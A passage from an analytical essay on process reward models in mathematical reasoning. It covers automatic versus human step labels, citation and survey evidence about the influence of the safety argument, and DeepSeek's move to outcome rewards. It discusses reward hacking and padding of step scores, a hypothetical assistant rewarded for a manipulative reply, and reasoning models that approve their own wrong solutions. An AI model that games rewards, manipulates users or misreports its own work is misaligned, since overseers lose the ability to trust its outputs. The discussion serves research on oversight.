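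The rows differ in solution quality as well as label source, because PRM800K contains solutions by a GPT-4 model and the other datasets contain solutions by weaker models. The cleanest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same solutions with labels from either the judge or completions. Judging the step directly scored 6.4 points higher than using completions.

Completions fell behind human labels as the problems got harder. On GSM8K, Qwen's completions beat human labels at finding errors (74.0 against 68.2), but on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, they scored 19.8 against 44.3. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved nearly every Omni-MATH solution, passing 95.0% of the sound ones and finding the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones.

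Zhang's team also found that, in a large share of solutions, existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the line that states the final answer. If a PRM scores such a solution by its lowest-scoring step, it is mostly checking the answer.

### The systems side by side

| System | Source of step labels | Do the labels depend on the final answer? | What the team measured | Use of the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
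| DeepMind's PRM, 2022 | People | Slightly | Final answers, trace errors | Choosing answers, training |
| OpenAI's PRM, 2023 | People | Not by design | Final answers | Choosing answers |
| Math-Shepherd, 2023 | Completions | Entirely | Final answers, label accuracy on 160 steps | Choosing answers, training |
| OmegaPRM, 2024 | Completions, at points chosen by search | Entirely | Final answers, step accuracy on a small test | Choosing answers |
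| Implicit PRM, 2024 | None | Entirely | Final answers | Choosing answers |
| Qwen's PRM, 2025 | Completions and an AI judge | Partly | Final answers, first error | Choosing answers, finding errors |

Only the first two systems have both safety features. Only DeepMind's team measured errors in reasoning traces, and only they used human step judgements to train the model that writes the solutions. They used fewer than 10,000 of these labels. None of the six teams used a process reward model (PRM) to monitor a model in operation.

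Qwen's PRM is a partial case. After the comparison above, Zhang's team kept a solution for training only if the judge and the completions placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. The label no longer depends only on the outcome, because the judge assesses the step itself, but no person approves the step. Lightman's team had made a similar substitution in their smaller experiment, using a large PRM in place of the labellers, though that PRM had itself learned from human labels.

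Other systems separate the two features more sharply. FOVER, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, gets step labels from formal verification tools, which check a step's logic regardless of the answer it leads to. RoCo-PRM, from *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), more unusually gets them from a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. Each step's label is how confident that routing was. The label needs no answer key, so it has the second feature, but it lacks the first because no person is involved. It is hard to see why routing confidence should reassure an overseer.

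Later work still uses some human labelling. Zheng's team list hybrid methods such as ActPRM, which uses annotators only when the automatic signals are uncertain, and a medical system that expands about 8,000 human-curated examples. But the field is generally moving away from human supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* divides the field into five levels, from human judgement of each case to a loop in which models, rewards and tasks develop together.

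The six systems are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they don't show what share of later work kept the safety features. To estimate that share, a coder could fill in the same columns for a random sample of citing papers. Two coders would probably agree more often on where a label came from than on why the authors wanted it.

### Are step rewards easier to game?

Adopting step rewards could make systems less safe if they were easier to exploit than outcome checks. Zheng's team rates outcome reward models (ORMs) as the most resistant to reward hacking and thinks process reward models (PRMs) are particularly vulnerable to padding, where a model earns reward by writing longer or emptier steps.

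In PRM800K, they measured a standard deviation in length of 71.7 tokens for single steps and 50.6 tokens for whole solutions. They infer from this that step-level signals are noisier and so easier to exploit.

The figures are puzzling because a solution's length is the sum of its step lengths. PRM800K has about eleven labelled steps per solution, so if step lengths varied independently, solution length would have a standard deviation of about 71.7 × √11, or 240 tokens. A standard deviation of 50.6 would require short steps to offset long ones almost exactly. The smaller figure may be for the average step length in each solution, but Zheng's team do not describe it that way.

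Even if the figures are right, they describe the length of text in a fixed dataset, and do not show that a PRM scores long steps higher or that a model trained against one would write them. The comparison also overlooks that an ORM is a learned model, which can be exploited like any other and does not check answers against a key. In mathematics, the reward that is hard to game is a program that compares final answers. That is a rule-based reward, the category Zheng's team rates as the easiest to exploit when its rules are wrong.

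Training a model directly on a PRM's scores is a stronger reason for concern. Agrawal and colleagues, citing two 2025 papers, warn that the model can exploit systematic quirks in the scores without reasoning any better. The method of combining step scores matters too. If a model's reward is the sum of its step scores, ten mediocre steps at 0.5 earn 5.0 while three good steps at 0.9 earn 2.7, which rewards padding. PURE, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, bases the reward on the worst step instead, so the same solutions earn 0.5 and 0.9.

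Zheng's team warn that automatic labels can create an "Echo Chamber Effect", in which a reward model learns from data that a similar model produced and fails to detect the same mistakes. A plausible mistake then earns reward. Human labellers also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones.

Whether outcome checks are safer depends on what counts as gaming. A model can't easily get credit for a wrong answer, but it can get credit for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, such as reaching 12 through "2 days in a day."

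### The case for automatic labels

Supporters of automatic labels can reply that these labels still locate errors. In an example that Wang's team took from a Hungarian school exam, their ORM scored a wrong solution at 0.84 and a right one at 0.73. Math-Shepherd gave the wrong solution's faulty steps between 0.38 and 0.53, and the steps shown from the right one at least 0.85. Wang's team chose that single case, but the ProcessBench results collected by Zheng's team offer broader support. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with the agreement filter, scored 73.5, while a model of the same size trained on human labels scored 56.5. For finding wrong steps in mathematics, machine labelling has overtaken the original method of human labelling. The gain came from combining completions with a judge of the steps themselves, so it does not support using labels that depend only on outcomes.

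The other common defence, cost, explains why later methods removed people from the process, but making labels cheaper does not restore the missing property. Qwen's results also weaken the claim that removing people was necessary in mathematics, since PRM800K was free to download and its labels carried over to problems harder than the ones people had marked.

The best defence comes from DeepMind's own paper. Its ORM learned to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Math-Shepherd estimates the same quantity by sampling completions, so its PRM learns to predict something closer to what DeepMind's ORM predicts than to what DeepMind's PRM predicts. As the first section reported, DeepMind's ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

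Part of that difference comes from how outcome labels are assigned. When a solution starts well and fails later, the outcome label marks even the early steps as wrong. An ORM that has seen only the early steps has no information about the later failure, so its predictions will tend to match the human label. But Uesato's team got similar results when they looked only at the final step, where the whole solution is visible. So in grade-school mathematics, outcome training does seem to teach a model to recognise sound reasoning. Qwen's GSM8K result also suggests this.

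Uesato's team warned that mathematics may be a special case, because in other domains bad behaviour can help produce a good outcome. For example, an assistant's manipulative first reply might make a user easier to please. A program that scored replies by how often they led to a satisfied user at the end of the conversation would give the manipulative reply a higher score, though a person judging that reply by itself might object.

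## How well do citations and stated reasons track real influence?

Asking authors is the most direct way to learn whether the papers they cite influenced them. In 2018, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed 9,380 authors about the influence of 17,154 references those authors had cited (*How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, 2022). Respondents said that 54% of the references had minor or very minor influence on their research.

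### Asking authors about their references

The team chose 15 academic fields and ranked the papers published in 2000, 2005 and 2010 by the citations they had received up to 2015. They drew five papers at random from each percentile, so that obscure papers were as likely to appear as famous ones. For each paper, they drew five papers from 2015 that cited it. They emailed 63,049 corresponding authors from the citing papers, and about 15% finished the survey.

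Each author answered the same questions about two references, usually from the same paper. Because people differ in what they call influence, this let the team compare two ratings by one person. The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" A score of 1 meant the paper would have been very similar without the reference. A 4 meant the reference had shaped a core part of the work, such as the choice of theory or method, and a 5 meant it had motivated the entire project.

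The team excluded self-citations because people rate their own work generously. Of the remaining references, 17.6% scored 4 or 5. In the team's statistical model, the chance of a 4 or 5 rose with the number of citations a reference had, from 6.2% at one citation to 15.6% at 1,000 and 20.6% at 10,000. That goes against the suspicion that people cite famous papers mostly for show.

The survey also included an experiment on whether citation counts change what people think of a paper. A random 15% of the forms opened with the reference's citation count and its rank in its field, and the rest omitted both. Authors then rated the reference's quality as a percentile. Seeing the citation information lowered ratings of papers in the less-cited half by about 3 points for overall quality and 5 for generalisability, but made no substantial difference to ratings of papers in the more-cited half. The team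 regards these modest effects as a lower bound, because the authors had already cited the papers and many would have known their standing.

The experiment covers only perceived quality. Teplitskiy's team also found that authors discover highly cited papers earlier, hear of them more often from colleagues and read them more closely, but these are correlations. The team suspects that they mostly reflect real differences in quality.

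These results suggest that a citation of a paper as heavily cited as *Let's Verify Step by Step* is more likely than average to reflect real influence, but that most such citations still do not. If the paper's citation count is between 1,000 and 10,000 and the model's figures apply here, 22 to 29 authors in a sample of 140 citing papers would report a major influence. The model's ratio between famous and obscure papers is safer to apply here than its absolute percentages. Its 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations is below the raw average of 17.6% for all references, probably because the model controls for factors such as the author's expertise.

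The 15 fields did not include computer science, and the closest were telecommunications and electrical engineering. The references were also 5, 10 or 15 years old when cited, whereas most papers on step-level rewards cited the founding papers within three years.

*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that authors had found 58.2% of their references before the project or in its early stages. References that they found while drafting the manuscript scored about one point lower on the five-point influence scale than those they knew before they began. It would therefore be useful to ask groups working on step-level supervision when they first read the founding papers. A group that found them while drafting cannot have chosen its topic because of them.

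### Works that authors credit but hardly mention

Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, invited corresponding authors from 57 journals to name the works that had most directly inspired their paper's central hypothesis or method. They collected this information mainly to test systems that recommend literature. Each invitation listed up to eight references from the paper's bibliography, and respondents could choose from the list, name something else or reply that none of them fitted. The team delivered 12,681 invitations and received 2,295 replies, of which 1,733 identified at least one scholarly work.

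Among 313 papers with complete reference lists, authors named 839 works but had not cited 89 of them (10.6%). The real share may be higher, because the shortlist contained only works that the paper cited.

Even when authors cited a work that had shaped their paper, they seldom wrote that it had. Pandey's team used a classifier to label citing passages that describe building on a work's ideas, framing or method. Of the 1,640 named works with available citing text, only 124 (7.6%) received the label. Other works cited in the same papers received it 1.8% of the time, so citing text is a weak signal of influence. The classifier's mistakes do not explain the low rate. Two people read the passages for 40 named works without the label and found no description of building on the work in any of them. Of the 27 labelled passages they could judge, they confirmed 17.

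This is a serious problem for judging influence from the sentences that cite the founding papers. A coder who counted only passages of this kind would miss more than nine in ten of the works that authors say shaped them. Part of the gap comes from the definition. Pandey and colleagues did not count using a dataset or applying a method unchanged as building on it, so training on PRM800K would not qualify. A coder can find that kind of use in the methods section, but an idea that changed a group's plans may not appear there or in the citing sentences.

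Authors' own reports can also mislead, because many authors don't respond. About 82% of the invitations for *MUSES* brought no reply, and 85% of the authors whom Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed did not finish the survey. Suppose, using invented figures, that the safety argument influenced 10% of the authors who adopted step-level supervision, and that 32% of those it influenced answered a survey about it, compared with 16% of the rest. The influenced authors would then make up 18% of the replies. Neither team can tell how much nonresponse skewed its own results, because it has no answers from the people who didn't respond.

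People may also misremember why they cited a paper. Teplitskiy's team asked in 2018 about papers from 2015. People who took up step-level supervision in 2023 would now have to recall their thinking from before reasoning models existed. The corresponding author may be the wrong person to ask, since a colleague may have added the reference.

People may also give the answer that reflects well on them. Teplitskiy's team tested for this by checking whether authors reported more influence from famous papers when the form displayed citation counts, and found no measurable effect. The result is reassuring about prestige, but the test did not cover safety, where an author may feel that expressing concern is the respectable answer. Machine learning is also poorly represented in *MUSES*, where computer science and mathematics together account for 65 of the 1,633 usable cases and the life sciences for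 901.

### A paper can matter when its argument does not

Both surveys measure the influence of a whole paper. *Let's Verify Step by Step* offered a benchmark result, a free dataset, a way of labelling steps, an argument about safety, and the example of a leading company willing to pay for a large amount of labelling. A reader can be influenced by any one of these and ignore the rest.

This has happened to classic works in other fields too. Teplitskiy's team mention Susan Leigh Star's complaint that papers citing her work on "boundary objects" tend to miss key characteristics of the concept. They also mention Mizruchi and Fein's finding that citations of a famous paper on why organisations come to resemble one another are only loosely connected to its contents.

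Four hypothetical research groups each publish a paper in 2024 that trains a PRM on PRM800K, cites Lightman and colleagues once after the words "process supervision", and gives higher MATH scores as its reason for training the model.

| Group | What happened before the group wrote its paper | Influence of the 2023 paper | Influence of its safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its members saw that the PRM beat the outcome reward model on MATH, and changed method | Major | None |
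| B | It was already training a PRM on its own labels and added the free dataset late in the project | Minor | None |
| C | The safety argument persuaded one member, who proposed the project, and the group wrote it up in terms of scores | Major | Major |
| D | Its members reasoned that OpenAI would not pay for 800,000 labels without good cause, and skipped the alignment discussion | Major | None |

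A coder following the protocol for citing sentences would record all four papers identically, as "uses" with accuracy as the reason. Teplitskiy's question about influence would separate group B from the others. Only a question about the safety argument itself would identify group C, but an interviewer who begins with "Did the safety argument influence you?" invites a yes. It would be better to ask first what made the group start the project, and only then ask separately about the result, the dataset, the company's example and the argument.

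Such a survey would need many replies. If a fifth of citing authors report a major influence, as the model predicts for very famous papers, and the safety argument accounts for a tenth of those cases, which is a guess, then 2% of citing authors belong with group C. A sample of 140 would contain about three of them. Hearing from 20 would take about 1,000 replies, or about 5,500 invitations at the reply rate of *MUSES*.

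### Authors who add safety language

Authors may claim a safety purpose that had little to do with their choices. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the term for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety, and suggested three ways it happens. People may treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Companies may report safety gains to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

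Ren's team checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. To get the capability scores, they took 12 standard capability tests and scored each model on the single dimension along which models differed most. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A test of graduate-level science questions, used in research on scalable oversight, had a correlation of 78%. A test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, had a correlation of −67%, so more capable models did worse on it.

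GSM8K and MATH, the main benchmarks of the founding papers, were among the 12 tests that defined capability. Under this definition, a better MATH score is a capability gain and cannot also count as evidence of safety.

Ren's team also commented on step-level supervision directly. They wrote that people were increasingly using "scalable oversight" to describe process-based feedback and better mathematics rather than work on specific safety problems. One of the two papers they cited for this was Math-Shepherd, which is a poor example of safetywashing. Math-Shepherd makes no safety claim in the passages coded earlier, so if anyone presented it as safety research, it was other people.

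The correlation test can also be too strict. The DeepMind team measured trace error for a safety reason. Across the eight DeepMind systems tabulated in the first section, trace error and final-answer error have a rank correlation of 0.86, high enough for Ren's team to call the safety measure a capability measure. Yet the two systems without a reward model had almost the same final-answer error, and one had far more trace error than the other. A measure that tracks accuracy can therefore still distinguish equally accurate systems. Ren's team anticipated a version of this objection, that researchers could compare safety methods on a single fixed model. They replied that such norms are weak and that later work tends to ignore them. Their correlations come from models released by mid-2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

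*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) makes a broader complaint about "social claims", its term for statements in machine-learning papers about a method's social benefits or practical abilities. Researchers can gain money and influence from such claims, but nobody holds them accountable if the benefits fail to appear. They usually support the claims only with benchmark scores. Later authors can then cite a claim as established and gain authority and funding from a benefit that never materialised.

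This describes one way the phrase "safer and more interpretable" could pass from paper to paper in the PRM literature, but it does not show how often that happens. Kou's team argue from cases such as facial recognition and medical software, and do not count claims. They also say that experienced readers often dismiss social claims. If so, some of the safety language in these papers influenced neither the people who wrote it nor the specialists who read it.

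### Authors who leave safety out

Papers can also leave out a safety motive. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences reward better scores, and almost every paper that Birhane and colleagues coded appealed to performance. A group like Group C in the example, which cares about oversight but has measured only accuracy, has a good and honest reason to write about accuracy, because a reviewer could fairly object to a safety claim with no safety experiment behind it.

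There is little direct evidence that papers leave out motives such as safety, since even the DeepMind team, who left safety out of their abstract, argued for it in the body. The low figure in *MUSES* is indirect support. It shows that authors in many fields rarely write down which earlier papers shaped their work, but it doesn't cover motives.

Exaggeration and omission can occur in the same literature, and a simple count cannot separate them. The share of papers that mention safety is

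share mentioning safety = (share with the motive × how often they state it) + (share without it × how often they add it)

The following three literatures are invented, and all would look the same to a coder.

| Authors with a safety motive | How often they state it | How often other authors add safety language | Papers that mention safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
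| 25% | 25% | 1.7% | 7.5% |

In the middle row, 100 of 1,000 papers would have a safety motive, but only 30 of those would mention it. Another 45 would mention safety without having that motive. Counting mentions would give 7.5%, fairly close to the true 10%, but most of the papers counted would have no safety motive.

The same arithmetic corrects a program's labelling errors, but in that case a person can check the program by reading the passages it labelled. Reading a paper more carefully can't show whether its author was sincere, so the values in the two middle columns have to come from outside the text. Confidential interviews could supply rough values. Project proposals and internal planning documents would be better because people wrote them before they knew the results, although applicants to a safety funder have their own reasons to exaggerate.

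### Influence inside companies

Citations and stated reasons can reveal little about work that a company never publishes, and the founding papers came from two companies. Colleagues can pass on an argument in a meeting, and it may shape a product that has no reference list.

Some evidence suggests that this route is strong. Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, used the same survey to compare how authors had found their references. The odds of a higher influence rating were 1.8 times as high when the citing author knew the cited author personally, about 1.7 times as high when they learned of the work through a presentation, and only 1.1 times as high when they found it through a database search. Reported influence was highest when both authors worked at the same institution, and much lower when they worked at different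 institutions, even in the same city.

These are associations, and people may choose colleagues whose work already interests them. The survey also covered only works that authors had cited, and most of those authors worked in universities. If it applies to AI companies at all, it suggests that the safety argument was most likely to have influenced people who worked near the founding teams, where a citation index would record the least influence.

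The best-known candidate for such influence is OpenAI's line of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The company released the first, o1, in 2024. The evidence connecting o1 to the 2023 paper is testimony, mostly from Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author.

The earliest account is a talk Lightman gave to an online forum in July 2023, seven weeks after the paper appeared, which OpenAI published with a transcript. He described MathGen's aim much as he did in his later remark about its early days, and gave technical motives for the project. He said that GPT-4 seemed to have more mathematical knowledge than it could use, that writing out steps helped, and that training on human feedback was a powerful way to change a model's behaviour, so the team wondered what would happen if people gave feedback on each step. He discussed alignment at the end of the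 results, as "the final thing worth investigating", and explained the alignment tax there.

The talk covers its topics in the same order as the paper, with safety last, unlike the company's announcement. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to put safety first, so the talk's order is somewhat more believable. However, the host said several people in the audience had joined the forum for its mathematics group, and Lightman may have been speaking to their interests.

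Lightman also gave a reason why others had not used step-level feedback before. He thought much of the research had concentrated on outcome reward models "because it's so easy" to train them. This is his opinion about other groups, but he knew the field, and he put ease of training ahead of any argument about safety.

A second account comes from a podcast interview shortly after the release of o1, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman said he had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve the models' mathematics, and that the team had built "various different bespoke systems" for it. He was convinced about o1 when a model trained with a new method scored higher on mathematics tests than any of those systems. He also noticed that it would stop, recognise a mistake and try another route, which he had not expected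 from a language model.

The 2023 PRM was probably one of the bespoke systems, though Lightman did not list them. If so, he was describing the founding work as one of the attempts that o1 overtook. He did not name process supervision in this part of the interview. He did say that "one of the cool things" about o1 is that people can read its chains of thought, the property the safety argument valued, but he presented this as a feature of the result, not an aim. Noam Brown, a colleague on the project, said that much of the research leading to o1 had not worked out.

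The team is a firmer link than the method. TechCrunch (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, reported that MathGen is "considered instrumental" to OpenAI's reasoning models, but did not say by whom. Alex Wei, who worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that he was on the MathGen team. So the group that produced the founding paper went on to do some of OpenAI's most prominent work on reasoning.

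It is harder to establish what the o1 team took from the 2023 project. Ilge Akkaya, another member of the team, told Sequoia Capital that the models learn to think through reinforcement learning, and the interviewer acknowledged that the researchers could say little more in public. None of them said whether that training rewarded individual steps, final answers or both. The team could have taken the 2023 project's labelled data, its experience with step-by-step solutions, or just the conviction that models could reason better than they appeared to.

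Nearly all of this comes from one of the founding papers' nineteen authors, speaking in public as an employee. OpenAI's 2023 announcement also credited, among others, Karl Cobbe, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who may know whether the safety argument helped to win the labelling budget.

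## Would step-level supervision have spread without the safety argument?

To test a counterfactual claim, an analyst has to state what changes, what stays the same and how to measure the result. For step-level supervision, the question could mean either of two changes.

If DeepMind and OpenAI had published the same methods, scores and data without mentioning safety, any difference in adoption would show the safety argument's effect on readers. If nobody at either company had ever had a safety motive, OpenAI might never have paid for PRM800K, and readers would have had less to adopt. The argument could therefore have had no effect on readers but a large effect on whether the dataset existed.

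The answer also depends on how spread is measured. The obvious measure is the number of papers that use or extend the method, but that number might have been the same without the safety argument even if the method had spread at a different time or a different number of groups had kept human labels.

Even if researchers sincerely cared about safety, step-level supervision might have spread without the safety argument. A researcher who wanted both sounder reasoning and higher scores, and who would have trained a PRM for either reason alone, would still have trained one for the scores.

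### What each answer predicts

The four candidate answers from the first section differ in what they predict about the record.

| Answer | Work before November 2022 | Work after outcome rewards caught up, in 2025 | Uptake with the safety passages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Little interest in scoring steps for accuracy alone | Some groups continue and accept lower scores | Much lower |
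| Benchmark-led | Some groups score steps to raise accuracy | Groups stop, or move to tasks where step scores still help | About the same |
| Benchmark gains spread a safer method | Same as benchmark-led | Same as benchmark-led, and the safety benefit shrinks too | About the same |
| Independent arrival | Several groups already score steps | Work follows technical needs | About the same, perhaps later |

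### Scoring steps before the founding papers

By 2021, OpenAI had a performance reason to score partial solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and fine-tuned models of up to 175 billion parameters on it. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as their largest, to solve 80% of the problems. They concluded that the field needed methods that scale better.

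"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" used a verifier, an early outcome reward model, to pick the best of 100 attempts. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier scored each solution after every token, and eventually beat a version that scored only finished solutions. The team suspected that scoring throughout encourages a model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer.

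Cobbe's team noted that some right answers come from flawed reasoning, and that token-by-token scores make a verifier's judgements easy to inspect. They made no safety argument for either point. When they found that choosing among more than 400 attempts lowered accuracy, they suggested that a larger search finds solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly, and treated this as a limit on useful computation. Cobbe, Kosaraju and John Schulman, who went on to co-write the 2023 paper, therefore came to step labels from a project about accuracy.

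The step-aware verifier is a closer match because it used labels for individual steps. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022, Peking University and Microsoft) used a program to label the steps of wrong solutions. The program compared a wrong solution's intermediate results with those in correct solutions to the same problem. If the correct solutions pass through 7, 9 and 18, and a wrong one passes through 7, 9 and 8, the program labels the first two steps right and the third wrong. It also labels every step after the first unmatched one wrong. For tasks without numbers, a second model judged whether two steps meant the same thing.

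They led with benchmark results, reporting new records on six of eight tests. They also wrote that the scores show where a solution goes wrong, which "can help diagnose and improve the reasoning process". That fits the interpretability code from the earlier section, but they named no harm this diagnosis would prevent.

Step labels contributed little to the headline gain on GSM8K, from 74.4% to 83.2% (82.3% in the main results). The 74.4% came from a different model, PaLM. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 76.7% with ordinary majority voting, 80.0% when the team varied the prompts, and 82.3% with the verifier added, so the verifier as a whole accounts for 2.3 points. Other groups had less reason to copy this result than the 2023 one, where the PRM beat the outcome reward model by nearly six points.

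Math-Shepherd, a later paper partly from Peking University, lists a Yifei Li who is probably also the first author of the step-aware verifier. If so, one route to automatic step labels began before either founding paper, though Wang's team did cite OpenAI's human labels as what they wanted to replace.

These precursors count against the strong form of the safety explanation, that nobody would have scored steps without a safety reason. They do not show that the method would have spread as fast without one, because neither team had many human step labels or a result that made step labels look clearly better than final answers.

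### Did the safety motive pay for the labels?

The strongest case for a counterfactual effect is that a safety motive helped to pay for PRM800K.

OpenAI has not published its reasons for the labelling budget. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, attribute the investment in step labels to more detailed feedback, interpretability and easier credit assignment, but they worked at universities and give no evidence from inside OpenAI.

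GSM8K is the best available comparison. In 2021, OpenAI hired freelancers and a labelling company to write 8,500 problems with worked solutions, then released the data "to facilitate research". So OpenAI was willing to pay for mathematical reasoning data and give it away without publishing a safety argument. But GSM8K was a smaller project. At two to eight steps per problem, the contractors wrote between 17,000 and 68,000 solution steps, while PRM800K's labellers produced more than a million step labels. Writing a step takes longer than judging one, so the costs probably differed less than the counts.

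The size of this indirect effect depends on two quantities:

share of uptake lost = (1 − chance of funding without the safety motive) × share of uptake that needed the dataset

If there was a 70% chance that OpenAI would have funded the labels anyway, and 30% of later work needed them, removing the safety motive would have reduced uptake by 9% on average. If the chance was 20% and the share was 60%, it would have reduced uptake by 48%. All four inputs are invented. Only people inside OpenAI can narrow down the chance of funding, but a reader can estimate the share of later work that needed the labels from the papers' methods sections.

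The four later systems compared in the section on what people kept suggest that the share is modest for training and larger for evaluation. Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM, the implicit PRM and Qwen's released PRM all got their training signals from sources other than PRM800K, OpenAI's set of step-level labels. Three of the four teams also trained a PRM on OpenAI's labels, or compared their results with one, to show that their approach did as well or better. Without PRM800K, the teams could still have built their systems but would have lacked that baseline.

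Some researchers treated the 2023 result purely as a capability gain soon after it appeared. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among techniques that improve a trained model with little additional compute. It estimates that step labels raised performance by about 8% over outcome labels, a gain equivalent to roughly eight times as much training compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.001% of the original compute. Anyone who saw the result as a capability gain had a reason to adopt the method whether or not it was safer.

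### DeepSeek tries PRMs and drops them

For about twenty months after May 2023, researchers had both accuracy and safety reasons to use step-level supervision. Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with outcome rewards. Once outcome rewards could do as well on benchmarks, researchers who had adopted step labels for their benchmark gains had less reason to keep using them, while those who wanted reasoning that humans endorsed had as much reason as before.

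*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model without worked examples. The model wrote 16 solutions per question, and a program rewarded those with the right answer in the right format. DeepSeek's team used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The team reported that they had tried PRMs early in the project, and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

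1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
3. Training against a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the PRM to keep up adds cost and complexity.

They still considered PRMs good at choosing among finished solutions, but judged the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. They added that their failure does not prove the method cannot work. They published no scores for the attempt, so readers cannot tell how close it came to working.

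All three reasons concern performance and cost. The change is especially informative because two of the people who made it had helped to automate step labels. Peiyi Wang, first author of Math-Shepherd, and Runxin Xu, a co-author, also co-wrote the R1 report. They stopped using step labels when another method trained better models, as the benchmark-led answer predicts.

DeepSeek's team also rejected the premise of the founders' safety case, that models should follow reasoning people endorse. They argued that training on human reasoning caps a model's performance and prevents it from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

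DeepSeek nevertheless accepted slightly lower performance to make R1's reasoning more readable. Its first model mixed languages within a single chain of thought, so for R1 the team added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language, and kept it because people preferred the result. The team also trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts to grade the written reasoning as well as the final reply. It did not use step-level supervision for either purpose, which shows that researchers can care about the reasoning without adopting a PRM.

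*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common explanation for DeepSeek's choice. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, so a PRM is unnecessary there, but outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Such tasks, which have no answer key, were Ought's original concern. The guide also suggests that a model would not learn to correct itself if a trainer rewarded every step, but it offers no experiment to support this.

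### Can outcome training teach a model to judge steps?

A PRM might still have been worth training to find errors, the ability closest to the safety case. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ProcessBench, using ordinary reasoning models as judges.

| Model | How it learned | Finding the first error (average F1) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, 7 billion parameters | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
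| Qwen's PRM, 72 billion parameters | Completions and an AI judge | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Ordinary instruction training | 49.3 |
| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 83.5 |

The models trained to solve problems found errors better than the PRMs, which are trained to find them. The reasoning models had one advantage, because they can think at length before judging, while a standard PRM produces a score immediately. The two 32-billion-parameter models give a fairer comparison, and their scores differ by 34 points. Feng's team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards and tested it during training. On GSM8K and MATH, its ability to find errors rose sharply in the first 80 steps, faster than its ability to solve problems.

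PRMs also stopped helping at answer time. The team generated 64 solutions per problem with QwQ and with R1, then used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to pick one. This was exactly as accurate as majority voting on all three competition tests. OpenAI's PRM had beaten majority voting by 8.6 points in 2023, but the solutions it ranked came from a much weaker model.

These results weaken the practical case for step labels, but they do not show that models reason soundly after outcome training. Feng's team also asked each model to judge its own solutions to hard problems. On one problem from a Chinese mathematics competition, QwQ marked 55 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 2 of those were. R1 marked 39 as correct, and 10 of those were. An overseer who relied on such a model to check its own work would often accept wrong solutions.

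### A theorem on learning from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie asked whether outcome labels must contain less useful information than step labels. They modelled a task as a series of steps, each with a true reward. The learner receives every step's reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

Their method works like inferring the prices of groceries from the totals on many receipts. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules for scoring steps, and picks the rule whose step scores add up most closely to the observed totals. It then uses that rule to fill in the missing step rewards in new data, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. Jia and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted total reward of a new model is at most a constant times

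H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions with a known total, and |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation to how often the data-collecting model did. The number of solutions needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many. They conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from such factors.

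The theorem assumes that one fixed model collected the data in advance, that the true scoring rule is among the candidates, and that C is reasonably small. The last assumption is the weakest for language models.

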